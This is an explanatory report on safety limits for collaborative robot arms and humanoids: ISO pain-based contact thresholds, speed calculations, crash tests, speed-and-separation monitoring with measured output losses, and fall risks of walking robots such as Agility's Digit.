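The specification distinguishes two kinds of contact. In transient contact, which lasts less than half a second, the robot pushes the body part away. In quasi-static contact, the robot clamps the body part against something and keeps pressing. People tolerate a brief force better than a sustained one, so the thresholds for transient contact are at least twice as high.

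Researchers at the University of Mainz measured pain thresholds on 100 people for the German accident insurers, DGUV. They held each person in a test jig and pressed a measuring device against 29 points on the body, three times each. These tests covered only slow, sustained contact. They supplied pressure limits, but most of the force limits came from older literature, and ISO regarded those force limits as preliminary. The force limits therefore have weaker evidence behind them, even though they largely determine how fast an arm may move.

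ISO based its limits on pain because it did not want to accept even slight injuries, and because data on the injuries that robots cause were scarce. Researchers cannot injure volunteers to collect such data, but they can ask them to say when something hurts. This approach assumes that pain starts before injury does. Park, Han and colleagues (2019) state the same assumption for their tests on 90 Korean men in *Assessment of pressure pain thresholds in collisions with collaborative robots*. It seems reasonable for blunt pressure but less so for a blade, which can cut before it hurts.

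Some researchers consider the onset of pain too strict a limit. *Fraunhofer IFF Robots Punch People for Research* (Demaitre, 2016) describes a German institute that was hitting volunteers to find more useful limits. Others have found that ISO's limits do not mark the onset of pain very well. In *Assessment of Pain Onset and Maximum Bearable Pain Thresholds*, Han, Park and colleagues (2022) pressed on 29 body parts of 40 healthy men and found that pain began below ISO's limits, although the men could bear more than those limits allow. Very few had even minor bruises. Contact at the limit may therefore hurt, but it is unlikely to injure a healthy adult if the surface is blunt.

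A hundred people is a small sample for a worldwide standard, and the specification says its limits may change as more data arrive. Later studies have added subjects, including 112 in *A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions*, which covered impacts as well as pinching. But *Evaluation of force pain thresholds to ensure collision safety* (2024), a study of 37 adults, found that results vary considerably between studies. The gap between pain and injury probably offsets much of this uncertainty for healthy workers, but it offers less assurance for children or frail people, whom these studies did not test. ISO (2025) does not claim to protect these groups, since its scope excludes consumer products and places open to the public.

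### From a force to a speed

A force threshold is of little use to a programmer until it is converted into a speed limit. The specification does this by modelling the robot and the body part as two masses connected by a spring. The spring represents the body's soft tissue, and its stiffness, k, is the force needed to compress it by one unit of distance.

As in any collision, the energy available to compress the spring is ½μv². Here v is the speed at which the robot approaches, and μ is the combined mass m₁m₂/(m₁ + m₂), which engineers call the reduced mass. A spring that pushes back with force F has stored F²/2k of energy. The force peaks when the robot and the body part are moving at the same speed, because the spring is then at its shortest. Setting the two energies equal at that moment gives the highest speed that keeps the force within the threshold:

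v = F / √(μk)

Whether the two bodies bounce apart afterwards makes no difference, as Zanella and colleagues point out, because the force has already peaked.

The formula uses effective mass, which is the mass that takes part in the collision. A hand counts as 0.6 kilograms because it can move without taking the whole body with it. A thigh counts as 75 kilograms, the full weight of a person, because a standing person cannot pull it away. The specification sets the robot's effective mass at half the mass of its moving parts plus the payload. An arm with 20 kilograms of moving parts and a 5-kilogram payload therefore has an effective mass of 15 kilograms.

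Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi (2023) reproduce the specification's table in *Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction through Variable Impedance Control based on ISO/TS 15066*. It gives the chest a stiffness of 25 newtons per millimetre and an effective mass of 40 kilograms, and the hand 75 newtons per millimetre and 0.6 kilograms. The force limit listed for both is 140 newtons, which applies to sustained contact. The limit for a brief impact is double that, 280 newtons, so using 140 in the formula for permitted speed gives a result half as high as it should be.

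For the 15-kilogram arm and the chest, the reduced mass is 15 × 40 / 55, or 10.9 kilograms. Multiplying by 25,000 newtons per metre and taking the square root gives 522, and dividing 280 by 522 gives a permitted speed of 0.54 metres per second. For the hand, the reduced mass is 0.58 kilograms and the permitted speed is 1.35 metres per second. The last two rows of the table assume that the body part cannot move, so the reduced mass equals the robot's full 15 kilograms.

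| Body part | Reduced mass | Permitted speed at 280 newtons |
|---|---|---|
| Chest, free to move | 10.9 kg | 0.54 m/s |
| Hand, free to move | 0.58 kg | 1.35 m/s |
| Chest, clamped | 15 kg | 0.46 m/s |
| Hand, clamped | 15 kg | 0.26 m/s |

The robot is allowed to hit a free hand more than twice as fast as a chest, although the hand's tissue can absorb only about 0.5 joules before the force reaches 280 newtons, against 1.6 for the chest. A free hand is so light that the robot knocks it aside and keeps most of its 13.6 joules of kinetic energy. A hand against a table cannot move away, so the permitted speed falls by four fifths, to 0.26 metres per second. If the arm could reach both a worker's chest and a hand resting on the table, the designer would have to use that lower speed or keep hands off the table.

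### When the hand is against a table

The specification is unclear about how to treat a robot that hits a clamped hand and draws back at once. Kirschner, Mansfeld and colleagues (2022, *ISO/TS 15066*) found that the specification defines two kinds of contact partly by whether the body part can move and partly by how long the contact lasts, so a short blow to a hand that cannot move fits neither definition fully. Someone installing a UR10e, a common collaborative arm, could run it at 1.25 metres per second if they treated the blow as transient contact, but at only 0.28 metres per second if they treated the hand as immovable.

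Kirschner and colleagues checked the formula on four commercial arms with a force-measuring device. They did not test the higher speeds because they expected forces above the device's 500-newton limit. At the lower speeds, the force on the artificial hand should have been 280 newtons, but it ranged from 228 to 427, depending on the arm and how far it was stretched out.

A more accurate estimate of the robot's mass led to higher forces. For an arm made by Franka Emika, the specification's rule gave a mass of 5.5 kilograms, while a full model of the arm's dynamics gave 2.9. The lower mass raised the permitted speed from 0.40 to 0.55 metres per second, and the highest measured force rose from 289 to 413 newtons. For the back, however, the formula mostly overestimated the force and would have slowed the arms unnecessarily.

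These results are a good reason to measure the force instead of relying on the formula, at least wherever a hand could get trapped. But Kirschner and colleagues needed nearly an hour to find a safe speed for one body part at one contact point. They estimate that a modest check of three contact points and two body parts takes more than five hours, and the check must be repeated whenever the workstation changes. They conclude that this makes workstations that change often uneconomical. This would be an especially serious drawback for an AI-controlled arm that takes on new tasks every day, since flexibility is the main reason to buy one.

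### Crash tests with arms of 14 to 2,350 kilograms

Haddadin and colleagues, then at the German Aerospace Center, studied the injuries a robot arm could cause. At the crash-test centre of the German automobile club ADAC, they drove a 14-kilogram arm of their own design into a standard car-crash dummy at up to 2 metres per second. They then repeated the head impacts with three industrial robots weighing 54, 235 and 2,350 kilograms, using a simplified dummy head.

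For head impacts, the robots were scored on the Head Injury Criterion, which car-safety engineers calculate from the head's acceleration. A score of 650 corresponds to a 5% chance of serious injury. The largest robot scored 246 at 3.7 metres per second. At 2 metres per second, it did not score much higher than the 235-kilogram robot, although its effective mass was 28 times as great.

Once a robot is much heavier than a person's head, extra mass adds little to the force of impact. An effective mass of 4 kilograms produces about 70% of the force of an infinitely heavy robot, and 17 kilograms produces 90%. Haddadin and colleagues compare being hit by a huge robot to running into a wall at the same speed, which is unlikely to cause serious injury at 2 metres per second. For blunt impacts on a head that is free to move, reducing speed therefore protects people much more than reducing mass does.

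Impacts with low scores can still injure people. The criterion comes from the car industry and mainly separates life-threatening injuries from lesser ones. Haddadin and colleagues calculated that a heavy robot could break most facial bones at between 0.5 and 1 metre per second, although they assumed the highest bone stiffness values in the literature.

The robot's mass matters far more when the person cannot move away. In simulations of a head clamped against something solid, the lightweight arm hit the upper jaw with 1,200 newtons at 2 metres per second, and the largest robot with 23,600. Both forces would break the bone, but the lightweight arm caused no fracture at 1 metre per second. With a clamped chest, the lightweight arm pressed the ribcage in by 14 millimetres. The largest robot pressed it in by 228 millimetres, which would be fatal.

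The team also tested how much software could reduce injuries by detecting a collision and reacting to it. When the arm hit the dummy's head, the force peaked and faded within about 10 milliseconds, before the motors could remove much of the energy. Even an almost instant reaction did not change the injury scores, but soft padding lowered them. Detection helped much more when the arm slowly trapped a head. An arm that is almost straight can press extremely hard while barely moving, much as a person can push harder with locked elbows. Without detection, the arm could break the upper jaw if it made contact anywhere in the last 27 centimetres before it was fully stretched, and detection cut that distance to about 2 centimetres.

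A volunteer also let the lightweight arm hit him in the chest, abdomen and shoulder at 2.7 metres per second, and in the head at 1.5, without injury. If the arm's effective mass was about 4 kilograms, as in the dummy tests, today's formula would permit only 0.93 metres per second against the chest. That suggests a wide margin between the limit and an injury, but the evidence comes from one healthy person who expected the impacts. The researchers also had an interest in higher limits, since the robot maker KUKA was turning their design into a product. Their clamping results, however, support keeping limits strict wherever an arm can trap someone.

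### The payload and speed given up

Comparing the lightest and heaviest of these robots shows how much less an arm that may touch people can carry. The 14-kilogram arm could lift roughly its own weight and reach 2.7 metres per second. The 2,350-kilogram robot could carry 500 kilograms, about 36 times as much, but its top speed was only modestly higher, at 3.7 metres per second. Lighter robots don't always carry less, though. The 235-kilogram robot in the same tests had a rated payload of only 6 kilograms.

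The limits on contact make the difference in speed much larger in practice. If a factory ran the largest robot, which has an effective mass of 1,870 kilograms, without a fence, the formula would limit it to 0.28 metres per second where it could hit the chest of a person who is free to move. Where it could pin the person against a wall, the limit would fall to 0.04 metres per second, about a ninetieth of the robot's top speed. No factory would buy a robot to run it that slowly, so heavy work stays behind fences or other safeguards that keep people out of the robot's way.

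Smaller arms lose speed too. The arm in the worked example can touch a chest at up to 0.63 metres per second when empty, 0.54 with a 5-kilogram load and 0.43 with 20 kilograms. Suppose it averaged 2 metres per second behind a fence and spent 4 seconds of each 10-second cycle moving. At 0.54 metres per second, the same movement would take 15 seconds, so the cycle would take 21 seconds and output would fall by about half.

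Engineers have looked for ways to recover some of this speed. One is to choose postures in which the arm has less effective mass in the direction of a likely collision. Another is to control the motors so that the arm responds to a push as if it were lighter. Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi simulated the second method on two arms, and the speed limit calculated from the formula rose. Haddadin's tests suggest that this may not work in a hard impact, because the force peaks before the motors can respond. It is more promising for soft parts of the body, where contact lasts longer.

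### Knives, screwdrivers and sheet metal

An arm holding a sharp tool could stab someone while complying with the force limit. *Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, by Haddadin, Albu-Schäffer and Hirzinger, cites forensic tests in which a knife pierced bare skin at 76.5 newtons on average, and three layers of clothing at 173. The specification allows an arm to press on a chest with 140 newtons indefinitely.

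The specification also limits pressure, and a knife point exceeds those limits at almost any force. Under the specification, designers should also avoid sharp contact altogether, so an arm with an exposed blade would need a guard over the blade or a fence. These measures work as long as the designer knows what the arm will hold. They are less reliable when an AI system decides what the arm picks up, because the safety assessment covers only the tools and workpieces that someone thought of in advance.

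A lower speed gives some protection even against edged or pointed objects. *Towards Unconstrained Collision Injury Protection Data Sets* (2024) reports tests in which three such objects struck stand-ins for human hands, with effective robot masses of 3 to 9 kilograms. Across all speeds up to 2 metres per second, 20% to 63% of the impacts cut the skin, depending on the object and the test series. Below 1 metre per second, the range was 0% to 32%. Below 0.5 metres per second, there were no cuts except with one object in one series, where the rate was 17%. Tendon or bone injuries occurred in fewer than 5% of impacts overall and in none below 1 metre per second. The stand-ins were free to move, and a hand trapped under the edge would have been injured more severely.

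### Limits in a settings menu

Users can change many of the limits on a collaborative arm. Hyundai Robotics' *Robot limiting parameters* gives defaults of 1.5 metres per second for the tip of the tool, 150 newtons of force, 350 watts of power and 50 kilogram-metres per second of momentum. If the arm exceeds a limit, it makes a safety stop. The user can raise the settings to as much as 5 metres per second, 1,000 newtons and 1,000 watts. If the motors could reach the higher speed, the arm would have about eleven times as much kinetic energy as at the default.

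Even the defaults don't guarantee compliance with the contact limits. The default speed is nearly three times what the formula permits when an effective mass of 15 kilograms hits a chest, and 150 newtons is slightly above the force limit for sustained contact with a chest or hand. The installer has to work out settings for each task and, as Garman advises, check them with a force gauge at the points where the arm could hit someone.

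Adjustable settings are useful because the same arm may work beside people one month and behind a fence the next, where a low limit would waste its strength. But they also let a technician raise the speed limit to meet a production target. This endangers everyone who has learned to trust the arm, and they may not notice the change until the arm hits someone. Fences are also easy to defeat, as the deaths in 1981 and 1984 showed, but a worker who climbs one mainly endangers himself and can see that he is doing so.

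If an AI system runs the arm and can change its force limit in the settings menu, the worst it could do depends on the highest limit the menu allows, or on the motors' maximum force if that is lower. Motors too weak to exceed 150 newtons would keep the AI from applying more force than that, but the owner could then never move the arm behind a fence and use it for heavier work.

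## Robot arms that slow down when people come near: how much output is lost

Speed and separation monitoring is another of the four ways of sharing a space in ISO's 2016 specification. Sensors measure the distance to the nearest person, and the arm slows as that distance shrinks and stops before the two can touch. The arm therefore does not have to keep to the contact limits, and it runs at full speed when nobody is near. In experiments, this method has reduced the arm's output by anywhere from nothing to more than four fifths.

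The simplest rule of this kind is a fixed speed limit, which requires no measurement of distance. When a technician goes inside the fence to program an industrial arm, ISO 10218 provides for a manual mode in which the tip moves no faster than 250 millimetres per second. The technician also holds a switch that stops the arm when they let go. At that speed, an arm that needs 0.2 seconds to stop travels at most 5 centimetres before stopping. This is fine for programming but far too slow for production. An arm that normally averages 2 metres per second, and moves for 4 seconds of each 10-second cycle, would need 32 seconds for the same movement. The cycle would then take 38 seconds, reducing output by 74%.

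### The protective distance

In automatic operation, the arm must stop if anyone comes closer than a protective distance. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (2026) explains that the 2025 revision of ISO 10218 moved the formula for this distance into a mandatory annex. The revision also ties the method more explicitly to functional safety, meaning the reliability of the sensors and controls that carry it out. The formula adds up everything that can close the gap before the arm is still:

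S = v_h(t_r + t_s) + v_r t_r + B + C + Z

The first term is how far the person walks, at speed v_h, while the system reacts (t_r) and the robot arm stops (t_s). The second is how far the robot arm travels, at speed v_r, before it starts to brake, and B is how far it travels while braking. C allows for a person's hand or arm reaching into the monitored area before the sensor detects it. Z covers errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot.

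Svarny, Tesar and colleagues (2019), in *Safe physical HRI*, calculated the protective distance for a KUKA arm moving at up to 1 metre per second. They assumed that a person walks at 1.6 metres per second, the standard's default, and that the arm takes 0.1 seconds to react and 0.43 seconds to stop. In those 0.53 seconds the person covers 0.85 metres. The arm covers 0.10 metres before braking and 0.22 metres while braking, so the protective distance is 1.17 metres. They set C at zero because nobody could enter their workspace undetected, and they allowed for the size of people's body parts separately.

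Nearly three quarters of that distance comes from the person's walking. Each extra tenth of a second of reaction time would add 26 centimetres. A faster arm needs much more room because it takes longer to stop and the person keeps walking in the meantime. At 2 metres per second, with the same braking, the distance would be 2.6 metres.

Solving the formula for speed gives the arm's highest allowed speed at each distance. The table uses values from *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions* (Parma, Tonola and colleagues, 2026): a reaction time of 0.15 seconds, braking at 2.5 metres per second squared, and an allowance of 25 centimetres.

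| Distance to the person | Highest permitted speed |
|---|---|
| 0.49 m | 0 |
| 1 m | 0.56 m/s |
| 1.5 m | 1.02 m/s |
| 2 m | 1.41 m/s |
| 3 m | 2.08 m/s |

*On Using Neural Networks to Learn Safety Speed Reduction in Human-Robot Collaboration* (Faroni, Spanò and colleagues, 2025) reports that many installations use cruder rules than this smooth curve, based on fixed zones or simply on whether a person is present. Typically, a laser scanner watches an inner zone, where any intrusion stops the arm, and an outer zone, where the arm slows down. In the paper's packaging trial, the arm stopped when someone came within 0.6 metres, regained speed in steps of 25%, and ran at full speed when they were more than 1.6 metres away.

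### Slowing down instead of stopping

A distance rule on its own stops the arm when the person is working closest to it, so if someone works opposite the arm all day, it will hardly move. Lucci, Lacevic and colleagues, in *Combining Speed and Separation Monitoring with Power and Force Limiting*, proposed that the arm should only have to slow to a safe contact speed by the time it reaches the person.

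The paper's example is a robot arm that has an effective mass of 14 kilograms, takes half a second to stop, and might hit someone's upper arm. Assuming the upper arm can't move away, the contact limits permit 0.23 metres per second at any distance. The paper uses a simple version of the distance rule, which treats the person as standing still or moving slowly and permits 0.2 metres per second at 10 centimetres and 0.8 at 40 centimetres. The combined rule adds the two limits, permitting 0.43 metres per second at 10 centimetres and 1.03 at 40 centimetres.

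Lucci and colleagues tested the distance rule, the contact limits and a rule combining the two on a real two-armed robot, ABB's YuMi. The robot and a person opposite it made repetitive movements in the same space while a depth camera tracked the person. The arm approached the person 20% faster on average under the combined rule than under the distance rule alone, and 460% faster than under the contact limits alone. The 460% figure is a poor guide to ordinary use, because YuMi is weak enough to meet the contact limits at full speed and the researchers had to cut those limits to a tenth of their normal values before they had any effect. They measured speed rather than finished work because they thought task times would depend too much on the task they chose.

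Manzardo and Vidoni (2025) measured cycle time in *On the improvement of the combination of Power and Force Limiting*, but only in simulation. They pointed out that the combined rule still includes the time the arm needs to stop completely, although the arm only has to slow to the contact speed. Their version continuously calculates the shorter time needed to slow to that speed. A simulated UR5e arm made five pick-and-place cycles while a point representing a person followed a fixed path through the arm's workspace in 3 or 6 seconds.

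A cycle that took 10 seconds without interference took 11.8 to 12.2 seconds under the earlier rule and 10 to 10.8 under the new one. The advantage nearly vanished when the arm was slowed so that a cycle took 20 seconds without interference. Cycles then took 23.8 to 24.4 seconds under the earlier rule and 23.4 to 24.2 under the new one. This makes sense because an arm that is already moving slowly has little braking time to save. The simulation represented a person as a point on a fixed path, so it left out much of what makes people difficult to work around, such as hesitating or reaching for something they have dropped.

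### Twenty-seven volunteers

The best physical evidence on task time comes from *An experimental evaluation of robot-stopping approaches for improving fluency in collaborative robotics* (Scalera, Lozer and colleagues, 2024). A Franka Emika arm moved between four points, a task that took 30 seconds without interruption. Meanwhile, 27 volunteers walked back and forth along a line that entered its workspace. The researchers told them to keep a constant pace whatever the arm did.

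Each volunteer did this under three rules, all of which stopped the arm to prevent contact. One used a fixed zone based on the arm's worst stopping time, 0.40 seconds, and the task took 90.4 seconds on average. The other two continually recalculated how quickly the arm could stop from its current movement. The task took 42.5 seconds under the simpler of these, which used stopping times from a list. It took 35.5 seconds under the other, which calculated the shortest stop the motors could achieve, on average 0.17 seconds. This last rule needed a safety zone with a radius of about 0.47 metres around each part of the arm, compared with 1.75 metres for the fixed zone.

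In a second test, the volunteers walked around the robot's table, staying close to it. The arm took 45.8 and 55.4 seconds under the two adaptive rules. Scalera and colleagues left the fixed zone out of this test because it would have kept the arm stopped while someone was walking near the table.

Svarny and colleagues also compared several rules on a physical KUKA arm, which repeated a task 20 times under each rule while an operator periodically replaced one of the objects. Rules that were based on the distance to the arm's moving parts, and slowed the arm before stopping it, did better than those based on the distance to its base. The best rule slowed the arm to 0.42 metres per second, which is within the contact limits for the chest, when any tracked body part came within 1.33 metres. It stopped the arm only if the operator's head came within 0.60 metres, because the specification doesn't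 allow a moving robot to touch the head.

### From 41 laps to 789

Parma and colleagues report a much larger gain in simulation. A UR10e arm ran a continuous pick-and-place task for 15,000 seconds (just over four hours), with recorded human movements played back around it. The arm completed 41 laps under the classical distance rule, which assumes the person is always walking toward the arm at 1.6 metres per second. It completed 789 under the researchers' rule, which uses the person's measured speed and acceleration to predict the smallest distance.

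The nineteenfold gap is probably exaggerated. The arm averaged 15% of its programmed speed under the classical rule and 81% under the predictive one, which would suggest a difference of about five times. The predictive rule also let the arm leave its path to avoid the person, and the arm missed 7% of its target points. If one of those points is where the arm picks up a part, that lap may produce nothing. A third version with more freedom to swerve completed 994 laps but missed 37% of the points. The team also tried the predictive rule on a real arm, but compared how closely the arm followed its path, not how much work it finished.

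### Results from working factories

Tests in which volunteers walk into a robot's workspace every few seconds are severe, and factories have strong reasons to avoid such frequent interruptions. In *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells*, Bajrami, Nataraj and colleagues (2026) studied two cells already in production at two companies. A camera recorded where people stood and walked over several shifts. Most of the time they stayed in a small area in front of the fixture that holds the workpiece, and they rarely entered large parts of the safety zone. Using software, the researchers proposed shortening the protective distance in one cell from 1.74 metres to 1.44. Output rose by 9% on average across the two cells.

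That 9% is the gain over the old zones, so it does not measure how much output the cells still lost compared with fenced arms. Bajrami and colleagues call their figures indicative because the data come from only two cells. They could not persuade any other company to take part. Even the two participants were reluctant to change a safety concept that had already passed its acceptance tests, because any change requires a new risk assessment. Companies may therefore keep losing some output to conditional limits even when a better setting is available.

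*Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (Kim, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes AI-controlled arms on a live production line for electric motors. The researchers all work for Neuromeka, the South Korean company that built the system and owns the factory. Two arms, without a fence around them, inserted flexible cables into motors and soldered them. The arms slowed when something entered an outer zone and stopped when it entered an inner one. A worker came to load or unload parts every 12 to 15 minutes.

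The arms made 108 motors in about 5 hours and 10 minutes, or one every 172 seconds. Without safety pauses and slowdowns, each motor took 159 seconds on average, so the interruptions, including time for handling materials, made production take about 8% longer. An experienced worker needs 141 seconds per motor. The arms' slower pace therefore added more time than the safety system did, though using them freed the worker to test finished motors.

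Vendors' estimates need more caution. Veo, which developed a 3D sensing system called FreeMove, estimated that in one cell the arm would stop when a person was 1.3 metres away on average, instead of 3.9 metres with traditional sensors. It estimated that this would save 4 seconds each time someone entered. That would be nearly 7% of the working time in a cell that people enter every minute, but less than 1% on a line like Neuromeka's, with one visit every 12 minutes.

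The table gives the results as output lost compared with the same arm working undisturbed. The figures for the simulation by Parma and colleagues are based on average speed, which gives a smaller loss for the classical rule than the lap counts do.

| Experiment | Rule | Output lost |
|---|---|---|
| Manzardo and Vidoni, simulated, 10-second cycle | Earlier combined rule | 15–18% |
| Same | Their version | 0–7% |
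| Scalera and colleagues, physical, walking back and forth | Fixed zone | 67% |
| Same | Simpler adaptive zone | 29% |
| Same | Best adaptive zone | 15% |
| Scalera and colleagues, physical, walking around the table | Best adaptive zone | 34% |
| Parma and colleagues, simulated | Classical distance rule | 85% |
| Same | Predictive rule | 19% |
| Kim and colleagues, physical, production line | Slow zone and stop zone | 8% |

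### Why the losses differ so much

Most of the difference in Scalera's trial comes from how often the arm stopped and for how long. With the fixed zone, it stopped 20 times on average and lost about 3 seconds per stop. With the best adaptive zone, it stopped 7 times and lost about 0.75 seconds per stop. With the simpler adaptive zone, it stopped 16 times, but the stops were as short as with the best adaptive zone. A smaller zone saves time mainly because the person leaves it sooner.

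At 3 seconds per stop, one stop a minute would reduce output by 5%, and one every 12 minutes would reduce it by 0.4%. A crude zone may therefore be good enough where people seldom come near. The robot's schedule also affects how often it slows down. In *Learning-Based Safety-Aware Task Scheduling for Efficient Human-Robot Collaboration*, Faroni, Spanò and colleagues (2025) trained a neural network to predict how much the safety system would slow the arm during each available job. The arm then did the job with the smallest predicted slowdown, such as one on the far side from the operator, and cycle times fell. This works only if the jobs can be postponed.

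The tasks in the simulations and in Scalera's trial consisted almost entirely of movement, so every slowdown delayed them. An arm that moves for only 4 seconds of a 10-second cycle might lose about 40% as much output from the same visits, if people come and go at random. The losses in these experiments are therefore probably higher than they would be in many factories.

Much of the remaining loss comes from cautious sensing and assumptions. A rule that measures distance from the arm's base has to add the arm's full reach. For the KUKA, that moves the stopping line from 1.17 metres to 1.97 metres, even when the arm is pointing away from the person. Many scanners also can't distinguish a person from a trolley, so they stop the arm for both.

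But shrinking the zone does not always help. Bajrami and colleagues point out that a smaller zone means fewer stops for passers-by, but the arm must then move more slowly or brake harder. With the values in the speed table above, shortening the distance from 1.74 to 1.44 metres would reduce the permitted speed from 1.21 to 0.96 metres per second. An arm that carries heavy parts may not be able to brake harder, because that strains the drives and the load. The best size depends on how many people walk past, which the installer usually doesn't know until the cell is running.

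An average also doesn't show how much cycle times vary. Faroni and colleagues note that slowdowns make cycle times hard to predict, which complicates planning. If the next machine on the line needs a part every 12 seconds, an arm that takes 10 seconds on some cycles and 20 on others will sometimes leave that machine idle, unless there is a stock of parts between them.

### Do conditional limits recover most of the output?

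Slowing an arm only when people come near can recover output that a constant speed limit would lose, but a poorly chosen rule may recover none. Scalera's arm would have finished its task in about 90 seconds if it had run at a third of its normal speed throughout, with no sensors. It took just as long with the fixed zone. At half speed throughout, it would have needed 60 seconds, and both adaptive rules were comfortably faster than that, even with someone constantly walking in and out. Unlike the zones, a constant limit at either speed would not have prevented contact. Whether it would have made contact safe depends on the arm and what it was holding.

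The loss on Neuromeka's line was only 8% with an ordinary two-zone arrangement, partly because the worker approached the arm only a few times an hour. The case for adaptive rules is strongest when people work beside the arm for much of the day, but most of the evidence for them comes from laboratories and simulations. Fixed zones are common in practice. In a survey of German robot installers cited by Bajrami and colleagues, 75% said that safety standards limit the performance of collaborative robots.

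### When the sensors or the assumptions are wrong

Getting this output safely depends on equipment that works every time. If the KUKA's camera misses someone, the arm may hit them at 1 metre per second instead of 0.42, with nearly six times the kinetic energy. Svarny and colleagues warn that when something blocks the camera's view, the system can misjudge where a body part is. In 2019 no camera like theirs had a safety rating. Parma and colleagues report that companies have since begun selling certified systems that track people in real time, following a technical specification published in 2022.

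Even with a perfect sensor, safety would still depend on assumptions about how people move. Someone running straight at the KUKA at 3 metres per second would hit the arm about 0.3 seconds after crossing the line at 1.17 metres. The arm would still be moving at roughly half a metre per second, and the runner's own speed would add to the impact. Predictive rules rely even more on such assumptions. When Parma and colleagues ran theirs on the real arm, the arm was sometimes still moving toward the person after the predicted distance had fallen below the minimum. It was already braking or turning away, but the person had moved too suddenly for it to reverse in time. They suggest a larger allowance, which would lose some of the output they had gained.

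Neuromeka's system uses cameras to guide the soldering and a separate laser sensor to watch for people, so a blinded camera would not disable the safety monitor. But the monitor uses a neural network to interpret the laser data, so its reliability is in question, as the controller's is. Five hours on a production line, even without an accident, is no evidence that the monitor would meet the limit for most industrial arms of one dangerous failure per million hours.

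Bajrami and colleagues kept AI out of the protective system. Their camera only recommends a zone, which a safety engineer reviews, and the existing laser scanner still stops the arm. A camera error might lead to a poor recommendation, but it can't keep the scanner from working. But the zone stays the same until someone approves a new one. Adjusting it during operation would require a safety-rated vision system, which they expect to be considerably harder to build.

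The YuMi in Lucci's trial would have stayed within the contact limits at full speed even if its camera had failed, at least with blunt tools, but each of its arms can lift only half a kilogram.

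## Humanoid robots near people: slower, lighter, or made to stop

A robot arm fixed to a factory floor can stop at any moment, because its brakes hold it in place when the power goes off. A two-legged humanoid robot stays upright only because its motors keep correcting its balance. Without power it topples, and a full-size humanoid can weigh more than the person next to it, so switching it off may put that person in more danger than letting it walk on.

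A category 0 emergency stop cuts a machine's power at once. A category 1 stop keeps the motors powered until the machine has come to rest, and only then cuts the power. Agility Robotics, an American company, makes Digit, a humanoid that carries bins in warehouses and factories. Agility Robotics' *Built for the Real World* describes how the company first relied on a remote stop button and then added a safety controller outside the robot. If communication with that controller failed, the robot fell. Later versions have a safety computer on board and make a category 1 stop so that Digit can stop without falling over, according to heise online's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit*.

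A controlled stop depends on more working parts than a power cut does. Cutting the power stops an arm whatever is wrong with its software. A walking robot can stop under control only if its balance sensors, balancing software and motors all work for another second or so. Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations* reports that the functions of Digit's safety computer meet performance level d, the level most industrial arms need. But a robot can receive a reliable stop command and still trip while carrying it out. If the fault is in the balancing software, a controlled stop may not be possible.

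### Why balancing makes a fall worse

In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (September 2025), the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that full-size walking robots are not yet safe for people to be near. He starts with how people walk, on springy legs whose tendons store energy in one step and return it in the next. Purely mechanical two-legged walkers can go down a gentle slope without motors.

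Today's humanoids are stiff instead. Sensors in their feet measure the forces from the ground, and when the robot starts to tip, powerful electric motors drive its joints hard to bring it back. Most use a version of zero-moment point, a method more than 50 years old, and their makers seem to have added machine learning to it.

If the correction works, the legs push against the ground and remove the added energy within a few hundred milliseconds. If it fails, the legs may be in the air with nothing to push against, so they keep the energy as speed and hit anything in the way. Brooks has stood beside half-size humanoids and felt safe, but he warns that a robot twice as tall needs at least eight times the energy. He advises people to stay 3 metres away from a full-size robot while it is walking. He thinks the companies know about the danger, since their own videos don't show anyone near a walking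 humanoid without a big table in between.

A rough calculation supports Brooks's distance of 3 metres. Digit 5, which Agility unveiled in September 2026, weighs 129 kilograms and stands 1.81 metres tall, according to 智东西's *Agility发布Digit 5人形机器人* (2026). If its centre of mass is halfway up, a fall to the floor releases about 1,150 joules. A 10-kilogram leg swinging at 5 metres per second would add 125. Most of the energy in a fall therefore probably comes from the robot's weight and height, not its motors, although a flailing leg would hit sooner and with less warning. If the robot falls like a rigid pole, its head reaches the floor at about 7 metres per second, or 26 kilometres per hour. Digit 5 can work at a height of 2.2 metres, so if it fell with its arms raised it would cover at least that much floor. A step or two taken to regain its balance would use up most of the rest of the 3 metres.

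One reader asked Brooks why the robot could not cut its motors once it sensed a fall. He answered that the limbs would already be moving fast, like a falling axe, and that nobody wants a heavy metal machine landing on them anyway, so the robot has to avoid falling. The reader had already noted that a robot that cuts its motors early will fall more often, because quick leg movements can prevent some falls.

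Brooks has a commercial interest, since his own company makes wheeled warehouse robots, and he argues from mechanics and a near miss of his own, not from injury statistics. But Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026), a Bloomberg story, also describes legged humanoids as less predictable than similar machines on wheels and a bigger risk to people nearby.

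### Agility's reply

Another reader asked Brooks about Digit, a robot known for storing some energy mechanically in each step. Brooks agreed that it did, but said he had been much too close to one when it fell a few years before and had not dared go near a walking one since. He added that safety approval is hard to get even for wheeled robots, which cannot fall on someone just because they lose power.

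Someone from Agility then replied that older versions of Digit had fibreglass springs, but control methods had improved enough for motors to imitate the springs. They said industrial safety standards needed to expand to cover humanoids, and that this work was under way. In the meantime, Digit would operate in a workcell, an area that physically separates it from people, as regulators already accept for other robots. The person from Agility called a 24-month plan for a robot that could leave the workcell in industrial settings "a conservative timeline". Brooks advised them not to expect it that soon.

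Agility did not dispute that a falling Digit could hurt someone. It kept the robot separated from people, which restricts where it can work. At a Schaeffler car-parts factory, Digit worked behind a plexiglass barrier, carrying 25-pound (11-kilogram) baskets from a press to a conveyor in about a minute per trip. Brooks asks why anyone would build a humanoid for a place without people when a special-purpose machine could do the job. This short, fixed route is a good example of his point.

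Barriers also take up space. Daniel Diez, Agility's chief business officer, told Bloomberg that nobody can put 150 robots in a warehouse if each needs plexiglass walls measuring 10 by 20. If he meant feet, the enclosures would occupy about 2,800 square metres. Agility therefore has a strong reason to operate Digit without barriers. So far it has kept roughly to the timeline that Brooks doubted. 智东西 reports that the company plans early access to Digit 5 in the first half of 2027 and general sales at the end of that year.

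### The Figure AI lawsuit

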